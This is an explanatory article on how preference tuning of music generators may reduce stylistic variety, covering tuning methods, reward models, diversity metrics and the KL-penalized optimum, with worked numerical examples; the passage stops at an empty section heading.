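# Homogenization of Style and Loss of Diversity in Preference-Tuned Music Generators

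## How music generators are tuned on preferences

A music generator is a computer model that produces new music, usually from a short written description. Developers first train a base model to imitate a large collection of existing music. Many then use preference tuning, which trains the model further to produce more of what listeners prefer, or of what another model predicts they would rate highly. Listeners tend to like the tuned model's music better, but there is concern that tuning reduces variety, which is called homogenization. Tuning favours music that scores well, and that music may be less varied than what the base model could produce.

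Suppose a user asks a generator for "a sad folk song" ten times and gets ten polished songs with the same build-up: a lone guitar, a hushed first verse, strings, then a big last chorus. Preference tuning may have caused the similarity, but the folk recordings in the training data may also share that shape, or the sampling settings may allow little variation. To attribute the similarity to tuning, one would at least have to give the base model the same prompt ten times, under the same settings, and find more variety in its songs.

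Variety can also be lacking at different levels. The ten clips made from one prompt may resemble one another. The model's whole output may be narrow, so that requests for folk, techno and film music all return the same glossy sound and the same climb to a loud ending. Or the music that a culture hears may lose variety. Variety can be lacking at one of these levels but not another. A model could return nearly the same folk song every time and still respond to other requests in many different ways. A repetitive generator changes little in a culture where few people hear its output, while several generators, each varied on its own, could together crowd out music that none of them produces. Experiments on tuning measure clips and models, so claims about a culture need other evidence.

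### Tokens and noise

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) traces most current systems to two designs that became established in 2023.

An autoregressive generator produces music one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the earlier ones. These pieces are called tokens, and each is an entry from a fixed list. In a generator of notes, a token may stand for a pitch, a loudness or the start of a bar. In a generator of audio, the tokens come from a codec, a network that compresses sound into codes and turns the codes back into sound. MusicGen, a widely used open model, divides each second into 50 slices and represents each slice with four tokens from tables of 2,048 entries, so a 30-second clip takes 6,000 tokens. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible token and the program draws one at random according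 to these probabilities, so the same prompt gives a different clip each time. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Tuning changes the probability of a whole clip, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines the whole clip at once over a series of steps. During training, developers add known amounts of noise to real music, and the network learns to estimate what they added. To generate a clip, the program gradually removes the estimated noise. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns the direction from noise to music, and a solver follows it. The randomness in the output comes from the starting noise. Diffusion models are harder to tune than token models because they have no simple formula for the probability of a finished clip. Many recent song systems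 combine the designs, using a token model to plan the song and a diffusion or flow model to render the sound.

A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which the generator takes as an extra input at every step. Because the training collection pairs music with captions, the prompt makes music with similar captions more likely, but it does not pick out one piece. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "upbeat workout music", which fits a retro guitar solo as well as a technopop beat. Diffusion models often add classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Guidance makes clips follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces their variety, so it is one possible explanation, other than preference tuning, for ten similar folk songs.

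### The tuning loop

The objective in imitation training has no term for whether anyone enjoys the result, and the model learns to reproduce the weak parts of the collection as well as the strong ones. Cideron and colleagues argue that variety between clips is welcome in melody or performance, but that musicality and fit to the prompt should stay high throughout. The problem is largely whether tuning can remove the unwanted variation and leave the rest.

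Tuning repeats three steps. The model generates clips, a scoring method gives each clip a number called the reward, and the training program changes the model's weights to make clips with high rewards more probable.

Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, used this method to tune a small model that generates piano music as notes. In each round they gave the model eight prompts, each little more than a random tempo and time signature, and sampled eight continuations of each. They rendered all 64 with a sampled piano, cut them to ten seconds, and had an existing model predict how much people would enjoy each one. The training program then favoured the higher-scoring continuations of each prompt. Two hundred rounds took 50 minutes on a single graphics card. The program added no new music and only shifted probability among outputs the model could already produce.

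The reward in that experiment is instance-level, meaning it scores each clip without regard to the other clips the model makes. Most rewards in music tuning work this way.

### From scores to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces a clip token by token and receives a score at the end. Training raises the probability of the clip's tokens if the score is better than expected and lowers it if the score is worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the expected score, and limits how far one update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and compares each clip with others made from the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If four clips score 6, 6, 7 and 9, the adjusted scores are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6. Both methods usually include a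 KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Flow models need an adjustment first, because their usual sampler is deterministic after the starting noise. *Resonate* (2026), on sound generation, describes the standard fix of adding fresh noise at each step without changing the overall distribution, so that every step has a probability that training can raise or lower.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of clips made for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, explain how it avoids a separate reward model. For a preferred clip x⁺ and a rejected clip x⁻, training minimizes

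−log σ( β · [ log p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺) − log p(x⁻)/p₀(x⁻) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability before tuning, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that governs how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred clip gains on the rejected one, relative to where both began. Only the gap counts. Diffusion models, lacking exact probabilities, substitute a difference in denoising error. The pairs can come from a machine or from people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, sampled six clips per prompt, ranked them automatically, and paired each of the top two with each of the bottom two. The developers behind the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) had music experts rank groups of four clips and kept the pair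 with the widest gap in each group, about 2,000 pairs in all.

In expert iteration, a cruder method, the model generates many clips, and the developers keep the best and fine-tune the model on them by ordinary imitation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, generated 900 clips from 100 prompts, kept the 90 with the highest rewards, and trained only on those. This procedure can leave some prompts with no clips. It can still work better than the alternatives. In a competition entry that chained several methods, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, found that expert iteration raised the mean reward on 100 test prompts from 0.03 to 0.52, while a later DPO-style pass made no difference beyond noise. That pass ranked its pairs by fit to the prompt rather than by the preference reward, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

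### What the rewards measure

The most direct reward is based on human comparisons. People hear two clips and choose one, and a reward model learns to score each clip so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the probability that listeners prefer clip A to clip B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score. The reward model in *TuneJury* was trained on about 17,500 such pairs from four public collections, and it scores the preferred clip higher in 71% of held-out pairs. Part of the remaining error surely comes from disagreement among listeners, since a single score for each clip can't represent the preferences of two people with different tastes.

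Audiobox Aesthetics, a model from Meta, predicts ratings instead of choices. Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, collected ratings from 158 people on about 97,000 clips, split evenly between speech, sound effects and music, with three ratings per clip on a scale from 1 to 10. There are four axes:

- Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity, dynamics and the balance of frequencies.
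- Production complexity reflects how many components the audio contains.
- Content enjoyment is the open-ended one: emotional impact, artistic skill and the listener's subjective experience.
- Content usefulness is the likelihood that someone would use the clip as source material for new work.

On a separate set of 500 music clips, most of them generated, predicted enjoyment correlated with human enjoyment ratings at 0.66, which is respectable for a matter of taste but leaves plenty of room for error. Jonason and colleagues note that the model processes ten seconds at a time, so it cannot capture how a piece develops over minutes, and that it predicts an average rating, which ignores differences in taste. They also used it to score some famous piano recordings. A Chopin waltz got 7.60 for enjoyment, a Conlon Nancarrow study for player piano 6.40, and a John Cage sonata for prepared piano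 5.96, while white noise got 2.37. Few people would be surprised by that order, but tuning a generator on these scores would tend to favour music like the Chopin waltz over music like the Cage sonata.

The CLAP score measures how well a clip fits its prompt. CLAP uses two networks to convert audio and text into embeddings, lists of numbers, in a shared space where a recording and its description should lie close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, at most 1. It takes little compute and is easy to combine with other rewards. *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) adds it to two measures of likeness to reference audio and tunes on the sum. But fit to the prompt is a poor predictor of what people enjoy. Cideron and colleagues used a similar score from another model, MuLan, and found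 that users preferred the clip with the higher score only 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

### MusicRL and after

Researchers had been tuning note generators on hand-written rules of music theory since the 2010s. Tuning on human preference at scale began with *MusicRL*, from Google DeepMind. The company had put its text-to-music model MusicLM on a public website, where each prompt returned two 20-second clips and the user could award a trophy to one. The site gave no instructions about what to reward. The team discarded votes from users who had not played both clips, which left 300,000 comparisons.

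The researchers tuned three versions of MusicLM by reinforcement learning, using REINFORCE, a simpler forerunner of PPO, with a KL penalty. The first used automatic scores for sound quality and fit to the prompt, the second used a reward model trained on users' votes, and the third used the automatic scores first and the votes afterwards. Experienced listeners then compared clips from 101 prompts. Excluding ties, they preferred the three versions to the original MusicLM 83%, 74% and 87% of the time, respectively. Tuning clearly worked, as measured by listeners' choices between two clips. But the reward model predicted the users' choices with only 60% accuracy. When members of the team judged 156 of the pairs, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time.

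Human votes are expensive, and the 300,000 comparisons remain private. Much of the later work used automatic rewards instead. Tango 2 and TangoFlux, both from 2024, tuned sound generators only on how well the audio matched the text. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) combined automatic measures of text fit, audio quality and semantic consistency, which it describes as cheaper and easier to scale than annotation. Wang and colleagues tuned a small MusicGen separately on the CLAP score, Audiobox Aesthetics and SongEval, a predictor of musicians' ratings. Each run raised the score it was tuned on and lowered at least one of the other two. All three rose only when an audio-language model, which takes in sound and text, graded the clips on a written list of seven qualities.

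By 2026 preference tuning had become common in systems that generate whole songs. Modrzejewski and colleagues count 11 systems that report a preference or reinforcement stage among 25 song systems first released in 2025 and 2026. This slightly overstates the use of preference tuning, because the count includes an open model that was tuned on a reward but not on preferences. To avoid the biases of human preferences, Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Step 1.5*, tuned that model on signals from inside the model, such as how specifically a description matches the music codes generated for it. Other developers use several methods in sequence. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes supervised training, then DPO with a fixed set of pairs, then GSPO, a variant of GRPO that treats a whole sequence as the unit. In blind tests, professional raters gave the resulting model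 55.4% of the votes against Suno V5, a leading commercial generator. Suno and its competitor Udio have published no technical account of how they train their models.

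## How variety in generated music is measured

To test whether tuning has narrowed a generator's output, researchers measure the variety in a set of clips. Some measures compare the clips with one another, while others compare the whole set with a reference collection of human-made music. Measures of the second kind respond both to a loss of variety and to distributional drift, which is a shift away from the reference. A model can drift without becoming less varied. For example, all its music could become somewhat faster while the range of tempos stays as wide as before.

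### The effective number of clips

The Vendi score needs only the clips themselves. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where diversity means an effective number of species. Ten equally common species count as ten, while ten species of which one makes up nearly the whole population count as little more than one. To score n clips, one rates the similarity of every pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and enters the ratings in an n × n matrix K. For music, the rating is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the species' shares of a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

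Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Suppose a generator returns three clips, two of them identical and the third wholly dissimilar. The rows of the similarity matrix K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is about 0.64, and the score is the exponential of this, about 1.89. The score is slightly below 2, the number of distinct clips, because one of them makes up two-thirds of the set. It would be 1 if all three clips were identical and 3 if they were all wholly dissimilar.

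Averaging the distances between all pairs is simpler, but the average levels off as variety grows. In a large set with two, four or eight equally common kinds of clip, the average distance is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8. The average also ignores how features combine. For example, a set might contain four clips (slow piano, slow guitar, fast piano and fast guitar), with a similarity of 0.5 between clips that share only tempo or only instrument. If two slow piano clips and two fast guitar clips replace them, the average similarity stays the same, but the Vendi score drops from 2.83 to 2 because tempo and instrument no longer vary independently. Friedman and Dieng make the same point with coloured shapes.

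A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of clips, so a score from 20 clips and a score from 200 are not comparable. It also depends on the network that supplies the embeddings, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which applies the score to text, compares systems only under the same network. The score rises with any kind of difference, including wrong notes. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure of quality. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which studies a model that improvises chords under a live melody, pairs it with the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. A model that played random chords would score badly on that measure despite its variety.

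Like Audiobox Aesthetics, CLAP processes only ten seconds at a time. Averaging its embeddings over a longer song discards their order, so the score can miss a build-up that many songs share. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that long-range structure has no standard metric.

The formula also has variants that weight rare and common items differently. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends low-order variants (0.1 to 0.5) for measuring diversity because they respond more to rare items. A generator that lost only its rarest kinds of music might show little change on the ordinary score but a clear fall on a low-order one. The infinite-order variant is the most sensitive to duplicates. It equals 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and is 1.5 for the three clips above.

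### Distance from a reference collection

Fréchet audio distance (FAD) is the usual automatic measure in papers on music generation, although Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, designed it to judge programs that clean up noisy recordings. They used VGGish, a network trained to label YouTube videos, which turns each second of audio into 128 numbers. FAD summarizes the generated music by the mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g of these numbers, and the reference music by μ_r and Σ_r. The covariance records how widely the numbers spread and how they vary together. The distance is

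FAD = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr( Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½ )

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, a method for tuning on scores of whole sets, print the last term with a plus sign and without the 2. Taken literally, that version would give a positive distance between two identical collections. They also print the Vendi formula with K where K/n is meant.

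A worse FAD does not prove a loss of variety. When each clip is described by a single number, the FAD formula reduces to (μ_g − μ_r)² + (σ_g − σ_r)², where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and g and r mark the generated and reference clips. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with the same mean and half the standard deviation gets (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. A generator with the same standard deviation and a mean shifted by 0.5 also gets 0.25, and so does one with the same mean and 1.5 times the standard deviation, which is more varied than the reference.

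FAD can improve even when a model's output becomes less varied. Suppose, in one dimension, that the reference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the base model has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.8, which gives a distance of 0.64. If tuning moves the mean to 0 and halves the standard deviation, the distance falls to 0.25, and a paper could fairly report an improvement.

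The spread is also hard to interpret. Kilgour and colleagues pool the one-second windows from all clips before computing the covariance, so variation within a song counts the same as variation between songs. A generator that returned the same eventful song every time would still show considerable spread. Their listening test concerned sound quality, with listeners choosing which of two distorted versions of the same five seconds sounded more like a studio recording. FAD correlated with these judgements at 0.52, against 0.39 for the best older measure. This supports FAD as a detector of noise and distortion, which is what they built it for.

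FAD also depends on the sample size, the embedding and the reference set. Gui, Gamper and colleagues showed in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) that FAD falls as the sample grows, and at different rates for different generators. They correct for this by computing it at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. With the VGGish embedding, four of the five human recordings furthest from a common reference set were bagpipe music, perhaps because the network recognizes bagpipes unusually well. In MusicCaps, a widely used reference set of ten-second YouTube excerpts, 39% of the captions describe poor recording quality. When Gui and colleagues instead used a small set of studio recordings, the five closest excerpts were all Western pop and rock, whereas a broader reference set also brought up jazz and Latin music. Against a pop-heavy reference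 set, a generator that narrowed towards pop could score better than a more varied one.

Kernel audio distance (KAD) compares the two sets of embeddings without assuming that they follow bell curves. It also avoids the small-sample bias, though Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that its estimates still vary from sample to sample. Because KAD still measures distance from a reference set, it can rise either when the generated music drifts away from the reference or when it becomes less varied.

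### Clusters and neighbourhoods

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) proposed MAUVE audio divergence (MAD) as a replacement for FAD. MAD uses embeddings from MERT, a network trained on unlabelled music recordings. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups, and each collection becomes a histogram of how many clips fall into each group. MAD measures how far the two histograms diverge, with 0 for a perfect match. A histogram can show that a generator has stopped producing clips in one group and produces more in another, which a mean and a covariance may hide. But the single MAD score does not show which of these changes occurred.

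Recall and coverage measure more directly what a generator leaves out. Both use neighbourhoods that extend from a clip to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same collection. Recall is the share of reference clips that lie inside the neighbourhood of at least one generated clip. Coverage is the share of reference clips whose own neighbourhood contains at least one generated clip. Recall is more sensitive to generated outliers, because a clip far from all the others has a very large neighbourhood and can raise recall without representing much music.

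Coverage barely reflects how often a generator produces each kind of music, because one clip is enough to cover a neighbourhood. A generator could produce nearly the same song nine times in ten and still reach high coverage if the remaining clips varied widely and the sample were large enough. Conversely, a generator whose music was varied but unlike anything in the reference set would have a coverage of zero.

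Huang and colleagues tested how well such measures detect reduced variety. They used the smallest MusicGen model to make 11 sets of 5,000 clips from progressively fewer distinct prompts, down to one prompt for all 5,000, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, recall averaged 0.87 across embeddings and coverage 0.70. The MAUVE divergence, which they recommend overall, reached 0.59, no better than FAD at 0.61. These figures somewhat overstate performance because the researchers used the best-performing layer of each embedding network.

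However, recall also responded to changes other than variety. It ranked sets almost as well when the researchers disturbed the timing and pitch of the notes, and perfectly when they added noise, so a fall in recall after tuning could mean that the clips had become noisier. The researchers also reduced variety only by removing prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the measures would detect ten clips from one prompt becoming more alike.

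MAD's main advantage is that it agrees more closely with listeners' preferences. Across seven generators, its ranking correlated with those preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.14 for FAD, although with so few systems the result falls just short of conventional significance. The listeners compared pairs of clips for fidelity and musicality, not variety.

Measures in this group can also disagree, as Kim and colleagues found in *TuneJury*. Even when they agree, the reason for a large distance may be unclear. Under the heading "Diversity or drift?", *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used MAD and KAD to compare five generators with MusicCaps recordings. MusicGen was closest to the recordings on both measures. But two of the other models needed lyrics, which came from a set of only 50, and a third needed chords and drum tracks. The clips also ranged from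 10 to 95 seconds. Some of the distance may come from these differences in input and length, and neither measure can separate diversity from drift.

### Tempo, loudness and instruments

Another approach avoids embeddings and measures things that a musician could name. Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MADLIBS*, extract features such as tempo, key, instruments and variation in loudness from each clip, then compare their distributions with those of human-made music. Their interval-width ratio is

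W = ( Q_b(generated) − Q_a(generated) ) / ( Q_b(reference) − Q_a(reference) )

where Q_a and Q_b are two percentiles, for example the 10th and the 90th. If the middle 80% of human tracks run from 70 to 150 beats per minute and the middle 80% of generated ones from 100 to 130, the ratio is 30/80, or about 0.38. Making every generated track 20 beats faster would not change it.

A second ratio covers the extremes. It takes the region that holds the lowest or highest 5% of the reference and divides the share of generated clips in that region by the share of reference clips. The three generators that got the same FAD in the one-dimensional example look quite different on these ratios, assuming bell curves throughout:

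| Generator, against a reference with mean 0 and spread 1 | FAD | Interval-width ratio | Lower tail ratio | Upper tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the spread | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean shifted up by 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times the spread | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Keating and colleagues found that generated music had a narrower spread than human music in loudness variation but not in tempo. A single distance measure would obscure this difference. For categorical features such as key, which have no numerical spread, they measure the share of the most common category or the effective number of categories.

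The ratios depend on how well software can extract the features. Keating and colleagues found their tempo estimates unreliable on how beats subdivide, so they counted downbeats per minute and kept only the remainder after dividing by 60. This treats 40 and 100 as equal and puts 59 and 61 at opposite ends of the scale. Clip length also affects the ratios, since a 30-second clip has less time to grow louder than a 90-second one. Each ratio covers only one feature, so it does not show which combinations of features are missing. The set of slow piano and fast guitar pieces described earlier would have the full range of tempos and both instruments, although it contains no fast piano or slow guitar.

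The choice of reference is again debatable. Keating and colleagues use 10,000 tracks from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music. They assume that commercial music is even more varied, which would mean their comparison understates any narrowing. This is plausible, but they do not test it. A study of tuning could use the same formula with the base model's output as the reference, which would show directly whether the range had shrunk.

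### One prompt or many

All of these numbers depend on which clips go into the set. For example, two generators might each produce ten clips for each of ten prompts. The first makes a different song for each prompt but repeats it exactly all ten times. The second ignores the prompt and produces the same ten songs every time. If the songs are wholly dissimilar, both sets of 100 clips have a Vendi score of 10. But the within-prompt score, computed for each prompt separately and then averaged, is 1 for the first generator and 10 for the second. A user who asks several times for a sad folk song would get the same song each time from the first generator, while the second would return different songs that have nothing to do with the request.

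Preference tuning could affect within-prompt and across-prompt diversity differently, so each needs its own test. Measuring within-prompt diversity requires several clips from every prompt. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* takes this approach with text, scoring the continuations of each context before averaging. Measuring across-prompt diversity requires many different prompts, ideally with the same number of clips from each. Bai and colleagues evaluated *DRAGON* with one clip for each of 2,185 prompts, which measures across-prompt diversity but cannot be used to tell whether repeated requests give similar results.

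Measured variety also depends on how the prompts are worded. *VidTune* (2026), which presents a tool for making video soundtracks, compares four tracks generated from one repeated prompt with four generated from reworded versions of it. Over 20 prompts, the difference in variety was not significant. Rewording short prompts such as "lively busy music" increased variety on one of the measures, while long prompts already fixed the tempo, instruments and mood. A low within-prompt score may therefore reflect a detailed prompt. If the base and tuned models receive the same prompts, this effect applies to both, but very specific prompts could still leave too little variation for tuning to remove.

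### Agreement with listeners

Embedding-based scores are only useful as evidence about music if they correspond to differences that people hear. The most careful test of the Vendi score against human judgement used images. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) first checked whether people could tell which of two image sets was more diverse, using pairs for which the right answer was known. When the question did not specify an attribute, such as the colour of apples, people were right only 30% of the time with sets of four images and 27% with sets of eight, about what guessing would give. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 83% for sets of four and 53% for sets of eight. Accuracy on the larger sets rose to 78% when people were also asked to count the distinct colours or materials before answering.

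With this method, the researchers collected nearly 25,000 judgements on five image generators, and annotators agreed closely. The Vendi score picked the same set as the annotators in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 80% for the quarter of pairs in which people had counted a large difference. The choice of embedding made little difference overall. One network did well on real model outputs but poorly on sets where the background changed and the subject stayed the same, which suggests that it detected near-copies well but was too sensitive to irrelevant variation. By analogy, a Vendi score should detect a generator that has collapsed onto a few songs, but a small drop after tuning would be weak evidence of a change that listeners could hear.

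No equivalent test of the Vendi score seems to exist for music. The closest study predates current generators and used human-made tracks. In *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2021) had 115 people listen to pairs of four-track lists and choose the more diverse list. They compared these choices with distances computed from audio features such as tempo, pitch content and mood. For two pairs with obvious differences, 89% and 85% of people chose the list with the larger average distance between its tracks. For two subtler pairs, 76% and 58% did. The average distance matched the majority choice in all four pairs, but that is a very small number of pairs, and the features were not the learned embeddings that current papers use. Listeners who knew electronic music well agreed less with the computed distances, and less with one another, than listeners who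 did not.

Direct ratings of variety in generated music are rare. For *SAGE-Music* (2025), a generator of notes, six annotators each heard eight to ten outputs per model and rated the models for diversity. The new model scored higher than two older ones and about level with a third. The study shows that such a test is feasible, but it does not compare the ratings with an automatic score. Other published "diversity" ratings may measure something else. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) lists diversity together with richness, meaning how diverse and interesting a single piece is.

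A proper test for music would probably have to tell listeners what to compare, as the image study did. In Porcaro and colleagues' survey, around 80% of participants said that instruments, sub-genre and tempo had each influenced their choice. Two people who disagree about which set is more varied may therefore be listening for different things.

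## Why rewarding preferred music narrows the output

A generator can lose variety through tuning even if its reward is accurate and its training works perfectly. The reason lies in the objective that most tuning methods share, which is to raise the average reward without moving too far from the base model. For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model produces clip x, p(x) the probability under the tuned model, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

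Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x)/p₀(x) )

where both sums run over all possible clips. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as the tuned model concentrates on clips that the base model rarely makes. The constant β sets the price of this divergence, and β times the divergence is the KL penalty.

### The best possible tuned model

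*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

log p*(x) = log p₀(x) + r(x)/β + c

where c is the same for every clip. Exponentiating both sides gives

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is therefore the base model's own output, reweighted in favour of clips that score well.

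DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the optimum's formula for the reward, giving r(x) = β log( p*(x)/p₀(x) ) + β log Z. They put this into the usual choice formula, σ(r(A) − r(B)), where Z cancels because it is the same for both clips, and this gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore keeps the optimum if the choice formula describes listeners well and there are enough pairs to learn from. The result does not depend on tokens, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, use the same optimum for diffusion and flow models that generate images.

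Suppose that a base model responds to the prompt "a sad folk song" in four styles, and that every clip in a style gets the same reward:

| Style | Base share | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballad with strings | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Fingerpicked guitar | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Piano | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Unaccompanied voice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
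| Effective number of styles | 3.6 | | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At β = 0.1, the string ballads have a weight of 0.4 × e⁸, or about 1,192, and the unaccompanied songs have 0.1 × e², or about 0.7. Each style's share is its weight divided by the total of about 1,395. The effective number of styles, calculated as in the Vendi score, falls by more than half, while the average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.77.

### Why small differences in reward are enough

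Dividing the formula for one clip by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

The string ballads score 0.2 higher than the guitar songs, which multiplies their odds by 1.2 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, and no reward model for music is accurate enough to justify such odds.

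The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward, and GRPO changes that scale when it divides by each group's standard deviation. Clips that score 6.00, 6.00, 6.01 and 6.03 get the same adjusted scores as clips that score 6, 6, 7 and 9. A difference that no listener would notice can then affect training as much as a large one.

Songs that earn equal rewards don't become equally common either. The guitar and piano songs both score 0.6, and their ratio stays at 3 to 2 whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning never increases the share of the rarer of two equally good outputs relative to the other.

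As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the output with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) described this collapse for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and a run without the penalty by Jonason and colleagues suggests the same for piano music. In theory, a single clip rather than a style would get all the probability, since two recordings rarely get exactly the same score. If several outputs tie for the highest score, they keep their relative probabilities from the base model as β approaches zero, but they may not if training uses no penalty at all. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealized case in which all correct answers earn the same reward. The answer that was most common at the start still ends up with all the probability, because the model samples it more often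 and training therefore reinforces it more often. The analysis assumes that the answers are independent of one another, which is not true of a real network's outputs.

Papers disagree on whether the penalty prevents such a collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that for any β above zero, the optimum leaves some probability on everything the base model can produce. In the example, unaccompanied songs remain possible at β = 0.1, but a user would have to request about 1,900 songs to expect one. GX-Chen and colleagues examine whether all the high-scoring outputs keep a high probability, and find that under a weak penalty they often do not. The pressure toward collapse comes from maximizing the average reward, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, and the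 penalty opposes it, although the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper could suggest that the penalty is to blame.

That opposition can weaken during training because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the penalty acts only on outputs the model still generates. A style that makes up 0.05% of the output appears about once in 30 training rounds of 64 clips, so the penalty has little chance to bring it back.

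However, narrowing is certain only as β approaches zero. At ordinary values of β, it depends on which outputs score well. If the rewards in the example were reversed, with 0.8 for unaccompanied voice and 0.2 for the string ballads, the effective number of styles would rise from 3.6 to 3.8 at β = 1 before falling to 2.7 at β = 0.1. Mild tuning could therefore add variety if it favoured good music that the base model makes too rarely. The way developers build music rewards gives some reason to expect narrowing instead.

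### Averaging over listeners

A single score per clip has to represent everyone's taste. Suppose 60% of listeners prefer folk songs with strings, 40% prefer them without, and the base model makes equal numbers of both. A reward model fitted to their votes scores the songs with strings higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 1, the tuned model puts strings in 60% of its songs, matching the votes. At β = 0.1, it puts them in 98%, so the songs that 40% of listeners prefer almost disappear. Tuning a separate model on each group's votes would have served both groups.

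The narrowing follows from the formulas. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that tuning a language model on a single reward can amplify a majority preference to near-total dominance. The size of the effect in music remains a guess, because it depends on how far listeners' tastes differ and how weak the penalty is. Jonason and colleagues note that Meta did not disclose the cultural background or musical training of the people whose ratings trained Audiobox Aesthetics, so it is hard to say whose tastes would be in the minority.

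### Scoring without the prompt

Audiobox Aesthetics takes only audio as input, so the factor exp(r(x)/β) for a given clip is the same whatever the user asked for, and tuning pushes every genre in the same direction. Suppose a glossy mix adds 0.3 to the reward, and the base model gives a glossy mix to 10% of its folk songs and 50% of its techno tracks. After tuning at β = 0.1, those shares become 69% and 95%. The gap between the genres shrinks from 40 percentage points to 26, which reduces across-prompt diversity.

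The base probabilities still keep folk songs from turning into techno, so genres would probably converge in production and mood long before they converged in rhythm or instruments. Adding a CLAP score to the reward would help only where the glossy sound conflicts with the prompt, and few prompts mention the mix. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the reward favours one sound across genres, which is plausible but still a conjecture for music.

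### Scoring ten seconds at a time

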